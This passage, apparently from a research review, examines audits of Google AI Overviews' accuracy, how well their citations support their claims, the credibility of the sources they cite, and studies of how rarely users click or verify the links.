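The figures of 37% and 56% are therefore shares of all overviews. Among the correct ones, the share rose from about 42% to 60%. Even with 158 questions, a rise that large is very unlikely to be chance. Accuracy on these questions improved by about eight answers, which could be chance. For Gemini 3 alone, Oumi could assess 1,609 overviews. About 91% were correct, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported.

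Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. Both objections have some merit. One estimate is that about 3% of the questions are faulty, which could account for up to a third of the 9% that Oumi marked wrong. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model had failed, so everyday searches should produce fewer errors. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about three points of their scores on a corrected version that Google prefers. That answers the complaint about errors but not the one about everyday searches. Faulty answer keys also can't explain the unsupported claims, because Oumi checked those against the linked sources.

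Comparing Google's own tests with Oumi's suggests that search removes about two thirds of Gemini 3's errors. Without search, the model gave incorrect information 28% of the time in Google's tests, compared with 9% for AI Overviews in Oumi's. The comparison is rough, because the tests may have used different questions and, according to The Decoder, the overviews probably ran on a less capable version of Gemini 3.

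### Trending searches

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) tested real users' searches. Over 40 days from 13 March 2026, they took 55,393 trending queries from Google Trends, roughly half of them about sport, and ran them from a server in the United States. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of all the queries and 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

The Times's estimate that overviews give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour depends on how often overviews appear and how hard the questions are. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour. If every search produced an overview and 9% were wrong, there would be about 51 million wrong answers an hour. If overviews appeared on 13.7% of searches, there would be about 7 million, and fewer still if everyday questions are easier than SimpleQA's.

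Xu and colleagues used the model Grok 4.1 Fast to split the overviews into 98,020 atomic claims and compare each claim with the full text of the pages its overview cited.

| Verdict | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Loosely supported | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars will end at about 10:30 p.m. (a source gave this time for 2025) |
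| Sources disagree | 1.4% | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (another source gave 2023) |
| A source contradicts it | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (it loops around without entering orbit) |
| No source mentions it | 7.0% | Tickets for the Coachella festival are on sale at AXS |

The last three rows make up the 11.0% of claims that Xu and colleagues count as unsupported. Of all claims, 4.1% conflicted with a source, and the text that the software retrieved didn't address the other 7.0%.

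Some of that 7.0% may have been supported by pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which the software didn't read. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather caused a smaller problem. Overviews took live temperatures from Google's data feeds, and the numbers had changed by the time the software read the cited forecast pages. Only 48% of claims in the climate category passed, largely for this reason.

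The judge may also have been too lenient. Two people checked 100 of its verdicts, including 20 of the "clearly supported" ones, and disagreed with one of those 20. If 5% of all "clearly supported" verdicts were wrong, and those claims had no support, the unsupported rate would be about 15%, though 20 checks allow only a rough estimate. Even the lowest of these estimates conflicts with Google's statement that overviews show only information that web results support.

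### Health questions

In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues entered 3,611 health questions into Google from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. Physicians had written grading criteria for each question. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions.

The researchers treated each paragraph or bullet point as one statement. Of 24,060 statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation, 17.8% were headings or conversational text, and 10.9% cited pages that the software couldn't fully check. HallOumi, the public version of Oumi's detector, found support for 47.1% of the remaining statements, which made up about half of the total. One unsupported statement was advice to a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, which did not appear on any of the cited pages.

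HallOumi was stricter than people. Two coders judged 100 statements between them and found 67 supported. HallOumi recognised only 51 of those 67, a sensitivity of 76.1%. It correctly rejected 30 of the other 33, a specificity of 90.9%. The researchers used these rates to estimate what people would have found across the whole set:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

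Filling in the numbers gives (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) / (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7%. Because the correction depends on only 100 statements, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 69%.

GPT-4.1 then graded the overviews against the physicians' criteria. A criterion might award seven points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, or deduct eight for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Omissions accounted for 89% of the lost accuracy points, so the 54.2% score doesn't mean that nearly half of the overviews were wrong.

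Some of the errors were serious, though. The physicians had named a specific false or potentially harmful claim to avoid for 2,065 questions, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained one. A general check for factual errors missed many of these claims. Overviews did better on emergencies, referring people to care with suitable urgency in 94.9% of 413 cases.

HealthBench is a harsh test for search summaries. Its criteria suit chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than an overview's average of 283 words. About four in ten of the questions were multi-turn conversations that the researchers each joined into a single search. These features probably lowered the completeness score especially. They matter less for the harmful claims, because a short answer has less room for them.

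Overviews were also more likely to have no citations on high-risk questions (17.6%) than on low-risk ones (6.4%). Most of that gap disappeared among short, single questions, where the figures were 7.5% and 4.3%. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found something similar in 2025, when 50% of overviews about Covid had citations, compared with 92% on other subjects. Their Covid sample had only 74 queries, although they repeated them across many countries.

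### From a tenth to a half

| | SimpleQA questions | Trending searches | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Sentence | Atomic claim | Paragraph or bullet point |
| Evidence | The passages that the links point to | Full text of every page the overview cites | Full text of the pages cited for that statement |
| Pages the software can't read | Whole overview left out | Claims count as unsupported if no other page supports them | Statement left out if no readable page supports it |
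| Judge | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi |
| Unsupported | 33% | 11% | 53%, or 43% after correction |

Subject matter can't explain the gap between the last two columns. In trending searches, health had the highest share of supported claims of any category, at 94.8%, although only 74 overviews were about health. The questions differed more, since a trending query is usually a few words long and half of the HealthBench questions had more than 31 words. But within HealthBench, difficulty had only a modest effect. HallOumi rated 52.2% of statements as supported on the simplest questions and 46.3% on the most complex. When the researchers kept only short, single questions, the figure was 49.9%. Harder questions probably explain some of the difference between the audits, but not most of it.

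The unit matters a lot because, as with Vectara's summaries, more claims mean more chances for one to fail. If a sentence contains three atomic claims and each has an 11% chance of failing, the chance that at least one fails is about 30%. That is close to Oumi's 33%, although real errors tend to cluster, which would lower the rate per sentence.

The two audits nearly agree when the unit is a whole overview. In trending searches, 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported claim, as did 57% of the correct overviews from Gemini 3 in Oumi's test. The match is partly a coincidence, because overviews of trending searches averaged 13 claims and those in Oumi's test averaged only three sentences. But "one claim in nine" and "more than half of answers" can both accurately describe the same overviews.

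Agnoli's unit has the opposite effect because it is lenient. A paragraph passed if the sources supported at least half of its factual sentences. Something else must therefore explain the low result, and one likely cause is the choice of evidence. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, which measures groundedness. Agnoli and colleagues accepted only the pages cited for that statement, which measures whether the citation is correct. Oumi's test was narrow in another way, because it looked only at the passage a link pointed to, so a claim failed if the supporting sentence was further down the same page.

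Unreadable pages push the results in different directions. Xu's method counts some supported claims as unsupported. Agnoli's method drops a statement only if the readable pages fail to support it, which removes possible failures and keeps all the successes. If all the dropped statements were unsupported, the raw support rate would fall from 47% to 39%, and if all were supported, it would rise to 56%.

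The last possible cause is that the audits used different judges. Grok accepted the claim about the end of the 2026 Oscars based on a page about the 2025 ceremony. A stricter judge would have rejected it. HallOumi rejected about a quarter of the statements that people accepted. Webb reports that HallOumi++ made very few mistakes, but Oumi based this on only 25 overviews. Nobody has run these judges on the same overviews, so how much of the gap each cause explains is unknown. Xu's and Agnoli's teams have released their data, which would make such a test fairly easy.

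Anyone repeating the audit would have to use the saved overviews, because Google rarely gives the same one twice. When a query in Xu's sample produced overviews on different days, the text was identical in only 0.06% of comparisons. This variation also makes individual complaints hard to settle. Search Engine Journal describes an investigation by *The Guardian* in which a cancer charity condemned an overview for telling people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Google replied that many of the newspaper's examples were incomplete screenshots.

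### Whether overviews use worse sources than ordinary search

The audits also disagree about the quality of the sources. Aral and colleagues ran more than 11,000 queries in up to 243 countries in 2024 and 2025, and found that overviews cited more low-credibility sites than ordinary results did. Xu and colleagues found that the sites cited in overviews were more credible, averaging 0.732 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.611 for sites on the first page of results. On health, Agnoli and colleagues found slightly better sources in ordinary results, which agrees with Aral.

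Aral's team took its ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets and other media, and merged the medium and low grades. Xu and colleagues suspected that these broad categories hid differences between sites. But when they repeated their own comparison with ratings from the same organisation, overviews still scored much higher, so the choice of ratings is unlikely to be the main reason the audits disagree. Aral's team could find ratings for only about a fifth of the sites, so its result is weak evidence about the rest. The team also used older sets of questions, such as real Google queries collected for research, and finished collecting data months before Xu's team began.

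The results also depend on what overviews are compared with. Social media and other user-generated pages made up 41% of the first-page links in Xu's sample and 14% of the links in overviews. These pages get low scores, which lowers the first page's average. When Xu and colleagues looked only at sites that two other sets of news ratings covered, the overviews' lead shrank from 0.12 to less than 0.01. The lead seems to come mostly from citing less social media, and hardly at all from choosing better news sites.

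For health, Agnoli and colleagues compared overviews with the top five ordinary results, excluding videos and Reddit and Quora threads. This is a stronger baseline than the whole first page. Ordinary results linked more often to the Cleveland Clinic and Britain's National Health Service, and overviews to commercial sites such as WebMD and Healthline. Ordinary results also scored higher on four of six measures, such as whether a page names a qualified author and discloses its funding, but the differences were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation.

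Leaving out videos may have made the overviews look better than they are. In *Google's AI health summaries cite YouTube more than any medical source*, Jacobs reports an analysis of 50,807 German health searches in which YouTube received 4.43% of all citations, more than any other site. Google replied that 96% of the 25 most-cited videos came from medical channels. But those 25 videos accounted for less than 1% of the YouTube citations, so they reveal little about the other cited videos.

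In Xu's sample, about 30% of the sites that AI Overviews cited didn't appear anywhere on the first page of results, so Google's phrase "top web results" is a loose description. These sites were slightly more credible on average than the cited sites that did appear there.

### Why better sources would not be enough

Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of an overview's sources was largely independent of whether those sources supported its claims. In Oumi's test, for example, one overview stated that there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall of Fame's website, which lists him as a member.

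Agnoli and colleagues recommend that Google favour academic and government sites. This could prevent errors that begin with a bad page, such as the advice about eating rocks, but it wouldn't stop an overview from adding claims that a good page doesn't contain. Preventing that requires a separate check of each claim against the page's text. Aral and colleagues propose linking every claim to the exact passage behind it, which would at least make a missing passage easier to notice.

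The independence isn't complete, since support was highest in health, politics and science, where Xu and colleagues think reliable written sources are easiest to find. Their scores also apply to whole websites, so a careful article and a careless one on the same site get the same score.

### Why better citations would not make the answers right

In Agnoli's audit, how well the citations supported an overview was unrelated to its score for accuracy and completeness (correlation 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4% and those with citations scored 39.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

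Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer mostly from parametric memory, or that the system may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards. They also suggest that the pages may be out of date or differ from medical consensus, in which case following them closely wouldn't help. To separate these explanations, someone would have to ask the same model the same questions without search.

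The way the researchers measured accuracy could also hide a relationship between accuracy and support. Overviews lost most of their points for omissions, and citations can support only the claims an overview makes. HallOumi's frequent mistakes would weaken any correlation further. In Oumi's test, which asked for a single fact, accuracy and support were somewhat related. The sources supported about 68% of the claims in correct overviews and about half of those in incorrect ones. An unsupported claim is therefore some reason to doubt an overview, at least on short factual questions. But because about half of the claims in incorrect overviews were supported, finding support for one claim doesn't establish that the main answer is correct.

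Better citations would make overviews easier to verify, and deleting unsupported statements would remove some errors, but neither would add the warnings and next steps that the physicians found missing. To add them, the system would have to identify what a good answer should include and search for the parts it lacks.

Google could also show fewer overviews, as Agnoli and colleagues urge for complex or risky health questions. It already withholds some, but apparently not on the topics where claims are least often supported. Politics had one of the lowest rates of overviews in Xu's sample, at 7.5%, yet 93.7% of the claims in those overviews were supported. Withholding overviews on risky health questions would prevent some harmful advice, but it would also remove many overviews that correctly told people to seek urgent care.

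## Whether readers check

Browsing records suggest that people seldom click the links in AI Overviews, although Google advises them to because the text can be wrong. By checking the links, readers could catch many of the errors that remain after a search.

### How often people open the sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They opened a link in the AI summary on only 1% of their visits to pages with such a summary.

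The true figure is probably somewhat higher. Pew found the summaries by rerunning the searches in April, so some people it recorded as ignoring a summary may never have seen it. It also counted clicks on only the first three links. PPC Land's *Google disputes Pew study showing AI Overviews reduce clicks by half* quotes Google's complaint of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". A user study described in The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior* put the figure for desktop computers at 7.4%, which is still low.

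Chatbot users don't seem much more diligent about checking sources. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms*, reports a British survey in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. The survey came from a publishers' association, whose members lose visits when people don't click. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots, without drawing their attention to the links. The students used ChatGPT's links the most, with a click rate of about 12%. The sample is tiny, but these students rarely opened the sources even though their task was to judge accuracy.

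### Fewer clicks and less checking

People in Pew's panel also clicked an ordinary search result less often when the page had an AI summary, on 8% of visits compared with 15% for pages without one. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found that the gap remained after they adjusted for the wording of the query and each person's habits. But people may still ask different things when a summary appears, so browsing records alone can't establish that summaries cause the difference.

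Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested how overviews affect clicks to outside websites in an experiment with 1,065 Americans who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of participants noticed no change or weren't sure. On searches that triggered an overview, people who could see it made 0.38 outside clicks per search, compared with 0.61 for people who couldn't. With the overview, 72% of these searches led to no outside click, compared with 54% without it. On searches that didn't trigger an overview, the two groups behaved alike.

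This is strong evidence that overviews reduce visits to websites, but much weaker evidence that they reduce checking. Most people who click an ordinary result are looking for an answer, and an overview gives them one. Someone who no longer needs to open a page to find a museum's opening hours hasn't skipped a check. Tech Newsday's *Google searches without clicks reach 68% as AI features expand* (2026) reports that the share of American Google searches without a click rose from 60% in 2024 to 68% in early 2026, but some of those missing clicks would also have been to find an answer rather than to check one.

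In the experiment, people opened no outside page from the results in 72% of searches with an overview, so they can have checked the overview that way in at most 28%. The real share must be lower, since some of those clicks were for further reading or shopping. In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside overviews received about 8% of all clicks. That is roughly three to ten clicks for every 100 overviews, depending on which clicks the total includes.

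### Who checks, and how

People can also check an answer by running their own search instead of opening its links. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) recorded which pages 199 people opened while answering six multiple-choice questions. A chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones, all with working links, and a button below the chatbot opened a Google search for the question. One question was which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Asian elephants.

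Eighty-two people opened pages other than AI tools for all six questions, and 63 did so for none. Only 1% of those pages were links the chatbot had given, so counting clicks on the chatbot's links misses most of the checking. These results fit a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), in which the most common way to verify an answer was to look for more information online. Only 39 respondents said they never verified answers, and only 14 said they always did.

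The participants in Yazan's experiment probably checked more than they would at home, since they earned a bonus for each right answer and were given a search button. Even so, they were no more likely to look elsewhere when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to open other pages, and their trust helped them when the chatbot was right but hurt them when it was wrong.

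Opening more web pages also did not predict more right answers. This is partly because Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which search results conflict and took the wrong answer options from misleading pages. Searching would probably help more on easier questions.

Many people say they check selectively. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of participants decided whether to check based on how a mistake might affect them, and some checked only when an answer seemed odd. Considering the consequences makes sense, but people who check only odd answers miss the errors that look most plausible. People who ask detailed questions may also get no links to check. In the audit of health searches by Agnoli and colleagues, the questions that got an overview without links averaged 74 words, compared with 41 for those that got one with links.

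### What a search does for someone who checks

In *Catch Me if You Search*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how well people detect hallucinations when they can compare an answer with search results. For each question they took from TruthfulQA, they had three models write a true answer, a slightly false one and a very false one. The true answer about swallowed gum was that it passes through the body. The slightly false version added that gum often blocks the intestines, and in the very false one, gum wraps around the organs and causes uncontrollable laughter.

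Each of the 560 participants rated nine answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question. People in the third group had to run a search themselves, starting from a query already typed in, and upload a screenshot of the results.

| Answer | No search results | Three results supplied | Searched for themselves |
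|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucination | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucination | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

In a study by Nahar and colleagues, people without search results rated genuine answers 0.32 points more accurate than minor hallucinations. The gap grew to 0.62 points when the researchers supplied search results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. Although about nine in ten sets of results contained a correct answer, people still rated minor hallucinations closer to accurate than inaccurate.

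Only people who searched for themselves gave genuine answers higher ratings, and searching also made them more confident in those ratings. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people may be suspicious when an AI system supplies evidence for its own answer.

The search results lowered people's opinion of the model, from 3.55 to about 3.33 out of 5, presumably because they exposed its mistakes. This gives companies a reason not to make checking too easy. Search engines may have a similar problem. In the 2023 audit, the engines with the most precise links got the lowest ratings for usefulness.

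### Links as a reason to trust

A link can also persuade people who never open it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults search answers on subjects such as inflation and vaccine schedules. Some people saw the answers with links and others saw them without. Links made people trust the answers more and made them more willing to share them, and invalid or invented links had as much effect as valid ones.

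The text came from real AI Overviews, so an answer with a bad link could still be true. The experiment shows that people failed to notice bad links, but not that links made them believe falsehoods. Links clearly raised trust on inflation, police oversight and jobs lost to AI, but not on the other six subjects, which included gun control and vaccines. More encouragingly, people who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the answers.

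Labels that describe a model's confidence have a similar weakness. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 people a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a dose of blood pressure medicine. One wrong answer was to water a snake plant every day. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated correct answers only about 0.15 points higher than incorrect ones. A message of high rather than low confidence raised ratings by about as much, whether or not the answer was right. Icons showing that the answer had sources didn't significantly change how accurate people thought it was, but people couldn't open the sources in a screenshot.

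### When a more accurate system leaves more errors believed

If people check less because they trust a system more, some of the benefit of better accuracy could disappear. A simple formula shows how much:

errors that reach the reader = error rate × (1 − share checked × share of checked errors caught)

The invented numbers below compare an older system that gets 100 answers in 1,000 wrong with a newer one that gets 50 wrong. Casual readers rarely check answers from either system, while careful readers, such as lawyers preparing a filing, check nearly everything until they come to trust the newer system.

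| Reader and system | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Share checked | Checked errors caught | Errors believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual, older | 100 | 20% | 50% | 90 |
| Casual, newer | 50 | 5% | 50% | 49 |
| Careful, older | 100 | 90% | 80% | 28 |
| Careful, newer | 50 | 30% | 80% | 38 |

Casual readers gain almost the full benefit of the better system because they were catching so few errors before. Even if they stopped checking altogether, they would believe only 50 errors instead of 90. Careful readers end up believing more errors than before, because the system makes half as many but the share they miss rises from 28% to 76%. In general, readers believe more errors with a newer system only if the share they miss grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks.

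Careful readers could lose most of the benefit even if they didn't become complacent. The errors that remain after a search, such as real references that don't support the claim, can be harder to spot. If the careful readers still checked 90% of the newer system's answers but caught only half of the errors they checked, they would believe about 28 errors, the same as before.

The browsing data suggest that readers doing everyday searches are much closer to the casual case. Agarwal and Sen's results imply that people check at most 28% of AI Overviews from the results page. If they checked that many and caught half of the errors in them, they would still miss 86% of all errors. Making overviews more accurate would do far more for most users than relying on users to check. For professionals, how much less they check as a system improves matters a great deal, but none of these experiments followed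 the same people through such an improvement.

The formula also leaves out the harm of doubting a correct answer. In Yazan's experiment, people who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot rejected its correct answers more often.

### Ordinary search and expert checking

People who use ordinary search don't check much either. On Google pages without an AI summary, Pew's panel clicked a result on only 15% of visits. On some of the other visits, people presumably took their answer from the short extracts on the results page, which can also mislead.

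Searching can even strengthen a false belief. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and colleagues in which people who searched online to evaluate false or misleading news stories became 18–22% more likely to rate them as true. They also describe a study in which people checked claims either with a chatbot's help or by reading Wikipedia passages. Those who used the chatbot were faster and about as accurate overall, but its help lowered their accuracy when its explanation was wrong. This suggests the main concern with chatbots is that people will repeat the chatbot's mistakes, rather than make more mistakes overall.

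Links also help people who never click them, because they let others check sources on a large scale. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) examined 366,087 links from conversations with 12 models to see which news outlets the models cited. The audits of AI Overviews could not have measured how often sources supported the text if Google did not show its sources. These audits can pressure a company to fix a common fault, but they rarely help someone reading a wrong answer now.

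Experts don't always check references either. When Xu and colleagues surveyed computer science researchers, 39 of 94 authors said they copied reference entries without checking them, and 23 of 30 reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly. The survey was small, but it suggests that a specialist audience doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked the references.

### Designs that make checking easier

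Showing the evidence inside the answer seems to work better than linking to it. Warren and colleagues describe earlier research in which people engaged more with sources when they could open the evidence in a dropdown on the same page. In their own interviews, eight chatbot users generally preferred dropdowns to pop-up windows and liked extracts that showed which part of a source supported a claim. Ouyang and Narechania's students hovered over links more often than they clicked them, so a hover preview might reach people who would never open the page.

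Highlighting doubtful text has had mixed results. Warren and colleagues cite one experiment in which colouring parts of an answer by their factuality made the answer easier to validate. In another they cite, marking uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but also reject more right ones. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting reduced trust even when it marked some passages as highly certain. The added doubt didn't lead people to investigate; they clicked less and spent less time on the answers.

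A search button with the query already typed in takes little effort to use, and Nahar and colleagues recommend something similar for medicine and law. But their participants had to search, so the experiment can't show how many people would press the button by choice. In Yazan's experiment, where a similar button was optional, nearly a third of people never opened an ordinary web page.

Agarwal and Sen propose making source links more prominent. Overviews reduced clicks only when they appeared at the top of the page, which suggests that layout matters, although Google chose the positions and may place overviews lower for different kinds of question. More prominent links would bring publishers more visits, but a hurried reader would still have to find the relevant sentence on the page. Showing an extract from the source beside the claim removes that step. An extract would have helped expose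 the mistake about the James Webb telescope's exoplanet image, but not Lexis+ AI's outdated answer on abortion law, because that answer matched the case it cited.
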